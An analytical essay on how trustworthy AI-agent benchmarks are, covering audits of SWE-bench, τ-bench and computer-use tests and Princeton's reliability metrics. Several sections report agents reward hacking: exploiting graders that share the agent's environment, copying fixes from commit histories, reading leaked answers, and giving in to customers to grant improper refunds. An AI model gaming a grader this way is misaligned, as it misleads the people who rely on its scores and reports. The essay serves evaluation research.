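The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023. Its builders collected bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and the fixes the projects had adopted. The agent gets a bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works. This method produces thousands of graded tasks with little effort. But the projects' developers wrote many of the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work equally well.

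OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three engineers to a task, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it for almost every major model. Zhang and colleagues cite a check a year later which found that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests require a function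 with a specific name that the instructions never mention. In another, the instructions describe one bug but the tests cover three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3, not to all 500. It still amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of those tasks could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already within three points of that.

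OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test tasks or their answers had ended up in models' training data. It had GPT-5 question models from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

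Contamination makes unfair tests more misleading because a model that remembers the original fix passes them, while a competent model that has never seen the task fails. Memorization therefore helps most on the tasks with the worst tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

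In the second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed in parallel. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the counts leave out any defects that the filter missed.

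The defects were of four kinds, and only one of them inflates scores.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests demand details that the instructions never specified, so working solutions fail | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | Hidden tests check for requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to behaviour that the tests reject | Lowers them |
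| Low-coverage tests | Tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass | Raises them |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

A score of 80.3% looks suspiciously high when so many defects lower scores. A model with that score passes 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' and researcher's count, so at least 56 of the passes must be on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests account for some of these passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed the missing detail, remembered it or looked it up. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because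 some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on the benchmark in Artificial Analysis's ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI published its audit, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, Codex's combined score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. A buyer who followed the ranking would have changed their mind about which agent was better because the tests changed.

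DeepSWE's builders wrote its graders by hand to accept any working solution, and Zhang and colleagues consider these graders the strongest they examined. But when Zhang's team removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions, the graders gave full marks to at least one incomplete solution on 36 of 106 tasks.

### Customer service and computer use

Errors are just as common in some benchmarks outside coding. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and then checked every task by hand. They judged 25 to be flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy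 forbids. Another eight give the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the last eight have database or grading errors.

A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. The two lists share 20 tasks, and another nine appear on only one list. The benchmark is in poor condition by either count. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable even between careful teams, because deciding whether an instruction is ambiguous takes judgement. The choice of which tasks to drop matters a great deal, since removing the 25 on the other list roughly doubled agents' average pass^5.

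Computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs much as a person would, are also hard to grade because there are often several good ways to do a task and the grader may accept only one. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including all those where the models' verdicts differed.

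They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was impossible in 4.7%. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The causes varied by benchmark. WebArena's grader had rejected correct work in 5 of 23 failures. AssistantBench uses the live web, and the environment had blocked the agent in 5 of its 23 failures, for example with a CAPTCHA. WorkArena's grader checks records in a business database, and none of its 24 failure verdicts was wrong.

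If an agent scored 40% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, correcting them would raise its score to about 46%. But Dong and colleagues examined only failures. The same graders may also have passed bad work, so the audit can't establish whether the scores as a whole are too low.

### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also earn the score without doing the task as intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far benchmarks could be exploited in this way. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, an AI system that inspects a benchmark's code for weaknesses and then writes a program to exploit them. The program must go through the official test procedure and may use only the information and actions available to an agent under test.

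BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its programs got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The most common serious weakness was poor separation between the agent and the grader. Either the two shared an environment, or the grader relied on results that the agent's work could alter. Some benchmarks also left the answers where an agent could reach them.

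These results show that an agent can get a perfect score without any ability, but published scores may still be accurate, since an agent may never notice a flaw in the benchmark or may not exploit it. However, Wang, Li and colleagues mention one coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

To find out whether shortcuts have affected real scores, an auditor has to examine real runs. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require three pieces of evidence before they call a score misleading. The benchmark must have exposed a shortcut, the agent must have used it, and the grader must have given credit for the result. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but submits its own work, the run doesn't count. Where they can compare a run with one that didn't use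 the shortcut, they measure the inflation as

*G* = *S*_exploit − *S*_intended

They applied this method to 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, AutoLab, they found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 66.7% of the tasks. One task asks for an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best design has 60 comparisons and is public. The agent submitted that design, with no sign of having searched for one itself, and got full marks.

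An engineer at work would be sensible to use the known design. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can discover new designs. In the comparisons, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst cases the whole score came from the shortcut. However, the 66.7% applies to only one benchmark, and a language model made the initial judgements, which Shao and colleagues then checked against the saved records.

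### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score without analysing the logs behind it. They consider three objections.

One objection to log analysis is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. Its proponents reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable. SWE-bench supports this reply, since OpenAI recommended the benchmark's second version while models could still look up the answers in the project history.

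Another objection is that an agent that finds an unexpected route to the right result may have shown real ability, and evaluators should not dictate its methods. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in conditions. For example, copying a fix from a project's history won't help an agent with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

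The strongest objection concerns cost and accuracy. Logs can run to millions of words, so language models have to read most of them, and these models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for flawed airline tasks. GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that people had flagged, but 34% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, and 27% of its flags were false alarms. The models can therefore narrow down what people need to read, but they raise too many false alarms to be relied on for the final decision.

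In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) made log analysis a routine check of individual passes. They rerun the grader on the saved output, trace where the answer came from, compare the agent's final report with what happened, and repeat the task five times. All four checks were cleared by 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench.

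The other 65 passes on Agents' Last Exam were not necessarily false. A pass was rejected if nobody could rerun its grader, and an agent that succeeds honestly on one attempt may fail on the next. Inconsistent results across attempts were the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. But a deployer looking for assurance needs passes that somebody can confirm and repeat, and most passes on these benchmarks did not meet that standard.

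### How far repairs can go

Benchmark builders can reasonably reply that most of these defects are ordinary bugs, which people can fix and which agents now make much easier to find. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of them. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the agent was right about that often across all its major findings, about a fifth of the tasks had a major problem.

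However, the agent found only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. It also reported major problems in 13.2% of mathematics tasks but 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, where graders often have to judge behaviour instead of comparing an answer with a number. The tests that deployers rely on for evidence of safe behaviour may therefore be the least reliable.

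How well repairs hold depends on the benchmark's original design. The Berkeley team had a coding agent patch the flaws BenchJack had used, and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and only four benchmarks ended up with less than half their original share of exploitable tasks. After three rounds of patching, that share was below 10% on all four. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack found no further exploits, though it may have missed some. The benchmarks outside these four mostly need a new design that keeps the grader out of the agent's reach.

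Closing the shortcuts also does not fix unfair tasks. Patching worked well on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, yet OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken.

Repairs also have to continue for as long as people use the benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a single round of human review is not enough. Three engineers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI gave up on the benchmark 18 months later. Even a flawless public task loses value once its answer enters the training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. Models are less likely to have seen these tasks, but outsiders will find them harder to audit.

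Fixing a grader is clearly worth the effort for developers, because a better grader leads to a better agent as well as a more accurate score. Zhang and colleagues point out that when developers use a grader to improve an agent automatically, the agent can exploit any flaw in the grader.

Deployers gain less, because a perfect grader can only establish whether the agent completed the benchmark's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found an example in the 25 airline tasks left after they set aside the flawed ones. In 13 of the 25, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers push harder than the simulated ones would find that the two agents are not equally good.

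Both models are old, and 13 tasks is a small sample. Benchmark builders could also fix this particular omission by adding more persistent customers. They can fix other omissions that someone has noticed, such as not checking whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes every test. But even a perfect audit won't catch an omission that nobody has noticed, because auditors compare the verdicts with the task as its author wrote it.

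## Experiments that repeat and vary the same tasks

A single attempt at a task can't show how consistent an agent is, even if the task and grader are sound. Researchers therefore run the agent on the same task several times, and then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues did both in the experiment behind their four-part account of reliability.

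### The Princeton experiment

The experiments covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code, each with one short correct answer. The other consisted of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit ruled out 24 as faulty.

Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for every model that allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic. Agents that need a higher temperature to perform best may be less consistent than these results suggest.

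The team then tested the agent on five casual versions of each request, which GPT-4o wrote with typos and abbreviations. A formal question about a census became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In other runs, the tools returned the same data with renamed fields and reformatted dates. In still others, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

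### How the scores work

Rabanser and colleagues turn the results into twelve metrics, all between 0 and 1. The most important one for consistency looks at whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the cost of each run.

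The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, credits four readers with spotting the error. When Rabanser and colleagues announced the preprint, they reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but those figures were the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

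Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

The metric compares averages, so an agent still gets a perfect score if, after a rewording, it fails three tasks it used to pass and passes three it used to fail.

Predictability has two parts. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so an agent that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. To measure it, the team takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5. The overall predictability score is based on the Brier score, which depends on both parts:

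predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

For safety, GPT-4o reads each transcript and looks for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check, and for how severe the breach was. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because averaging it with the other three could hide a rare disaster.

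Developers can use the scores to see which kinds of unreliability to work on, but deployers can't convert them into a failure rate. An overall score of 0.89, for example, doesn't mean an 89% chance of any outcome. The Princeton team accepts that it can't estimate the probability of failure-free work for general-purpose agents, because nobody knows their operational profile.

### What the experiment found

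Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, with most of the difference in consistency (0.84 against 0.61). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the tasks may explain this. An airline agent has a short list of valid actions, so a slightly different reading of a request often leads to the same booking change. On the open web, an equally small difference can lead the agent to another site and then to another answer.

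Reliability lags accuracy by less than it appears to on a chart, because reliability scores start high. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, completes 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but still has a reliability of 0.70, since an agent that nearly always fails is fairly consistent. GPT-5.5 completes 79.5%. Its failure rate is 74% lower than Haiku's, and its reliability shortfall, the gap between its score and a perfect one, is 63% smaller. The lag is clearer on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent has a failure rate 76% lower than the least accurate one, but a reliability shortfall only 48% smaller.

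Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Costs on GAIA varied widely between repeated runs, which makes it hard for a business to budget.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and reformatted data. The good results on faults may be partly because the test was easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail for only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls instead of 20%.

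Rewording the tasks lowered accuracy more. On GAIA, the robustness scores for paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the same questions were worded in casual language. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy.

Paraphrasing a request can't reveal every kind of inconsistency, because the request's purpose stays the same. For example, if an agent did worse work whenever it disapproved of a task's purpose, its paraphrase score would not show this.

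Calibration, one of the two parts of predictability, improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the other part, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored only 0.57 for discrimination, barely better than guessing, while an agent that solved just 33% of the questions scored 0.80.

The shop from the earlier sections needs discrimination more than calibration. Suppose its agent reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which refunds a clerk should check.

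Safety improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Even with GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96, an airline would see a violation in roughly one conversation in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1. GPT-4o, by now an old model, made the judgements behind these figures, and Rabanser and colleagues leave checking them against human judges to future work.

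### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The team also ran all 50 τ-bench tasks to see how much the faulty ones had distorted the results. Accuracy, predictability and safety were almost always better on the clean tasks, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 67.7% and a calibration of 0.81 for that agent. On the original 50 tasks, the figures are 51.6% and 0.68.

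Wrong answer keys make calibration look worse, because an agent that solves a task and correctly says so is marked wrong and appears overconfident. A developer working from the faulty tasks might then try to fix overconfidence that the agent doesn't have. Consistency is less affected, since a wrong answer key can mark all five runs as failures, in which case the results still agree.

The Princeton team found problems in its own GAIA set-up as well. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and visit websites that hosted copies of the answers. The team closed all three leaks before publishing its final results. It also added a missing component. Without it, the agent had failed every task with an Excel file, and those repeated failures would have scored as perfect consistency.

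In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May. It showed small reliability gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 over their predecessors on τ-bench, and none on GAIA.

### Testing the consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. The claim is easy to check for outcome consistency.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success on a task is *q*, and it makes *K* independent attempts. The observed share of successes, *p*, has an average of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/*K*. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected score for the task is

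(2*q* − 1)² + 4*q*(1 − *q*)/*K*

An agent whose success is as random as a coin toss should score zero. With five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split evenly and are often lopsided. With three runs it averages 0.33, so scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

Accuracy has a larger effect. The table shows an agent that, like Agent B from the first section, has the same chance of success on every task.

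| Chance of success on every task | Expected outcome consistency, five runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.97 |

The agent's failures are equally random in every row, so its score rises from 0.20 to 0.97 only because it fails less often. An agent that fails 99% of the time also scores 0.97. This explains why the agents with 12.9% and 79.2% accuracy on GAIA both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

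The predictability score has a similar weakness. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate, *a*, scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though it reports the same confidence for every task.

Both scores become more informative next to the figure that an agent with the same accuracy would get without any steadiness or insight. For consistency, let *F* be the expected score of an agent that spreads its failures evenly over all tasks. The adjusted score is

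(*C* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

where *C* is the published figure. It is 0 for Agent B, and 1 for Agent A, which always solves the same tasks. The next table applies both comparisons to figures from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The accuracies fit three runs of each task (GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78), so *K* is 3 here.

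| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Same, if failures were random | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Adjusted consistency | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Same, if confidence always equalled accuracy | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5's consistency score is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, but its higher accuracy is enough to explain the increase. After adjusting for accuracy, GPT-5.5 is slightly less consistent, though with only 26 tasks the difference could easily be noise. Its predictability score of 0.84 is much higher than Haiku's, mostly because Haiku was wildly overconfident. But GPT-5.5 could have got the same score by giving its confidence as 80% every time.

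### Is reliability redundant with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers would not need separate reliability tests if they could raise accuracy to 100%, but call this argument "practically vacuous" today. Leading agents still fail many realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents approach perfect scores on the old ones. Until agents stop failing, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as Agents A and B.

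Judging by the formulas, the objection is stronger than this reply implies. Outcome consistency and the Brier score start rising long before accuracy reaches 100%, so a developer who worked only on accuracy would see both improve. These two metrics are therefore exceptions to Rabanser and colleagues' statement that they had designed their metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically bring reliability gains.

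However, their claim that equally accurate agents can differ in consistency holds up well. On GAIA, an agent with 30.8% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.73, while one with 33.2% has 0.58. Accuracy can't explain a gap that large, and with 165 tasks it is unlikely to be luck. The adjusted scores also support the team's main finding, since they show no sign that GPT-5.5 is more consistent than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench.

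A benchmark that agents have almost solved offers a better test of the objection. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark's faulty tasks and tested 20 combinations of model and scaffold on the resulting set of 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and the next few solved 38. The team then ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times on each task.

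The more accurate agents were also more consistent, in their verdicts and in how many tokens they used. This fits the redundancy view, but the sample is only five agents. The formula would also give more accurate agents higher consistency scores even if failures were random, with a score of about 0.79 at 93% accuracy.

The agents' confidence did not improve with their accuracy. They passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. No agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Confidence fell as more commands failed along the way, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. At that pass rate, an agent that always reported 93% confidence would get a predictability score of 0.93, and one that always reported 32% would get 0.56.

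If a laboratory told its agent to hand over any task on which it was less than 50% confident, the agent would hand over most of the tasks it had done correctly. The laboratory could not apply a standard correction for this underconfidence, because the error changes direction between benchmarks. Nearly all the agents in the Princeton experiment were overconfident on τ-bench.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that, near the ceiling, equal accuracy can come from failing different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it passed in one and failed in the other. Every task was solved in at least one of the three scaffolds they tried with that model.

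The redundancy objection is largely right about raw consistency scores, which add little once an agent rarely fails. So far, though, it is wrong about measures of an agent's ability to tell which tasks it has failed. If an agent fails 7% of its tasks and can't tell which ones, its owner has to check everything or accept the errors, just as with a much weaker agent.

### Wrong in the same way every time

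Repeated runs can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, and recorded how often they submitted a fix and how often the fix passed the tests.

| | Runs with a fix submitted | Runs with a fix that passed | Tasks with five fixes, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
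| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, and every fix failed. These tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. A company that tracked only whether its agent submitted a fix would see no failures on them. Each of these tasks also gets the highest possible score for outcome consistency, because every run had the same outcome. Gemini submitted fixes less often than GPT-5, but when a run ends without a fix, somebody can at least see that the job isn't done.

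In one task, Astropy, a library for astronomers, silently converted a certain kind of table data into another type. The right fix was to remove four lines. Claude instead kept the behaviour and warned users that it would change, taking 30 to 50 steps in each run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps, and all ten fixes failed.

Mehta compared GPT-5's wrong fixes using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Repeated wrong fixes for one task scored 0.85, compared with 0.53 for fixes to unrelated tasks. Part of that gap would be expected anyway, because any two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same file. Mehta also found that the repeated wrong fixes were more alike than those on tasks where the agent sometimes gave up, which is better evidence that the agent was repeating one misreading.

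Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these failures. Every model failed the same eight of the 50 tasks in every run. Mehta calls these tasks traps because the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the real fix. But OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, the same share as eight out of 50. If the tests were unfair, a model that failed a task the same way five times might have written a reasonable fix each time.

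Another part of Mehta's study avoids this problem. For ten tasks, Mehta applied the official fix in advance and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to notice that the bug was gone and leave the code alone. All four models edited it anyway in 60% to 90% of runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often. In the refund example, the equivalent mistake would be refunding a lamp the shop has already refunded.

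A common safeguard is to run an agent several times and accept the answer most runs give. This filters out random errors, but when most runs misread the task in the same way, it selects the wrong answer. Extra attempts help much more when they can be checked independently. Using the project's tests to choose among three attempts raised GPT-5's success rate from 44% to 58%. Telling the agent to explain the bug before editing, or to write a failing test first, barely changed its success rate.

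A consistency score also doesn't change when an agent goes from always right to always wrong. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares OpenAI models on 711 private business workflows. Versions of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests, but every matched version scored lower on these workflows. GPT-5.6 reliably failed some workflows that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed. Two-thirds of those failures came from doing too much, such as creating duplicate records, or from writing a wrong value. Toloka has its own leaderboard to promote, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks. Still, a business would have had good reason to rerun its own tests before upgrading on the basis of the public results.

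### Has measuring reliability improved it?

τ-bench provides a record of more than two years, because Sierra reported pass^k, the chance of succeeding on every one of *k* attempts, from the start. The second row below needs a short calculation. In an earlier version of Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the clean airline tasks, the best agent averaged 83.1% over five runs, which is 108 successes out of 130. All five runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. The only way to fit both figures is for the agent to have succeeded every time on between 17 and 20 tasks.

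| Test | Average success | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original τ-bench, leading agents, June 2024 | under 50% | about 25% (8 attempts) |
| Clean airline tasks, best agent, early 2026 | 83% | 65% to 77% (5 attempts) |
| Sierra's banking tasks, best scores, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| The same banking tasks, some months later | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |

Agents became far better at repeating their successes on the older tasks, even allowing for the smaller number of attempts and the removal of faulty tasks. When Sierra moved to harder tasks, much of the inconsistency came back, then began to shrink again. Judging by these results, agents become more consistent at a particular kind of task as they master it, but that consistency does not fully carry over to the next kind.

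More recent scores are hard to add to the series. Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard* warns that prompts and numbers of trials differ between submitters. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page ranked GPT-5.1 first on the successor's airline tasks with 80.0%, but that is an average, not a pass^k score. OpenRouter passes requests on to many model providers and uses the test mainly to compare them.

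It is harder to establish whether publishing pass^k caused any of the improvement. In the Princeton results, reliability rose more on τ-bench, where repeated success had been a published target since 2024, than on GAIA, where the usual score is plain accuracy. This suggests that publishing pass^k may have helped, but τ-bench is also the more structured benchmark, which would explain the difference equally well.

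The Princeton metrics are too new to have had much effect. The preprint appeared in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out that April. Calibration and safety had been improving before then. Rabanser and colleagues think this suggests that developers were deliberately training for both, but say they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page describes the same gains less carefully, as "evidence that intentional optimization works". That reasoning is circular unless somebody knows what the companies were training for.

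Consistency has improved in at least one family of models with no sign that developers specifically targeted it. In the business benchmark described in the first section, the rate of succeeding on all twenty attempts rose from about a third of the average success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 70% of it for Claude Opus 5 in the later round. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, and part of the rise follows from higher accuracy. The result is still evidence against the idea that consistency improves only when developers target it.

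### Training to the metric

If developers start to compete on reliability scores, they may find ways to raise them without making agents more dependable, as Rabanser and colleagues warn. The scoring formulas allow this in several ways. An agent that refuses every difficult task fails the same way each time, so it gets full marks for consistency. An agent that has learned its average score on a benchmark can report that figure as its confidence and appear perfectly calibrated. A developer can also train an agent to handle the seven types of tool error that the test injects, but leave it unable to cope when a supplier changes a tool's software.

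These are possibilities, and the Princeton results contain no clear case of a developer doing any of them, though something similar has happened by accident. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the leaderboard's managers withdrew a set of τ-bench results in December 2025 because the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

Pass^k is harder to exploit than the consistency score because an agent has to succeed every time and can't raise its score by refusing. A developer can still raise the score by training on tasks very similar to the test. To address this, Rabanser and colleagues recommend a benchmark that generates fresh variations, with new field names, reordered data and different faults, so that an agent can't benefit from remembering one version. They also recommend that evaluators retest agents periodically as tools and data change.

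Training agents towards a benchmark does not necessarily make its scores misleading. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with 19 reproduction tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The twelve agents they tried scored between 84% and 100%, compared with 85% to 97% on the main benchmark, so most of their ability carried over to the new tasks. However, 19 tasks are too few to detect a modest drop, and the new tasks had the same format as the old ones. Nobody has tested whether improvements in reliability on one benchmark also carry over to work that an agent's developers have never seen.

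A repeated-run benchmark is therefore a better target for a developer than a single-run one, as long as the tasks keep changing and success counts for more than agreement between runs. A deployer can more safely reuse the method than rely on the published scores. The shop could take a few hundred old refund requests, run each one five times in its own scaffold, and reword them the way its customers write. It should include some requests that need no action, such as a second complaint about a lamp it has already refunded. Then it should have someone read the cases where all five runs agree, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

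## Comparisons with expert judgement and realistic work

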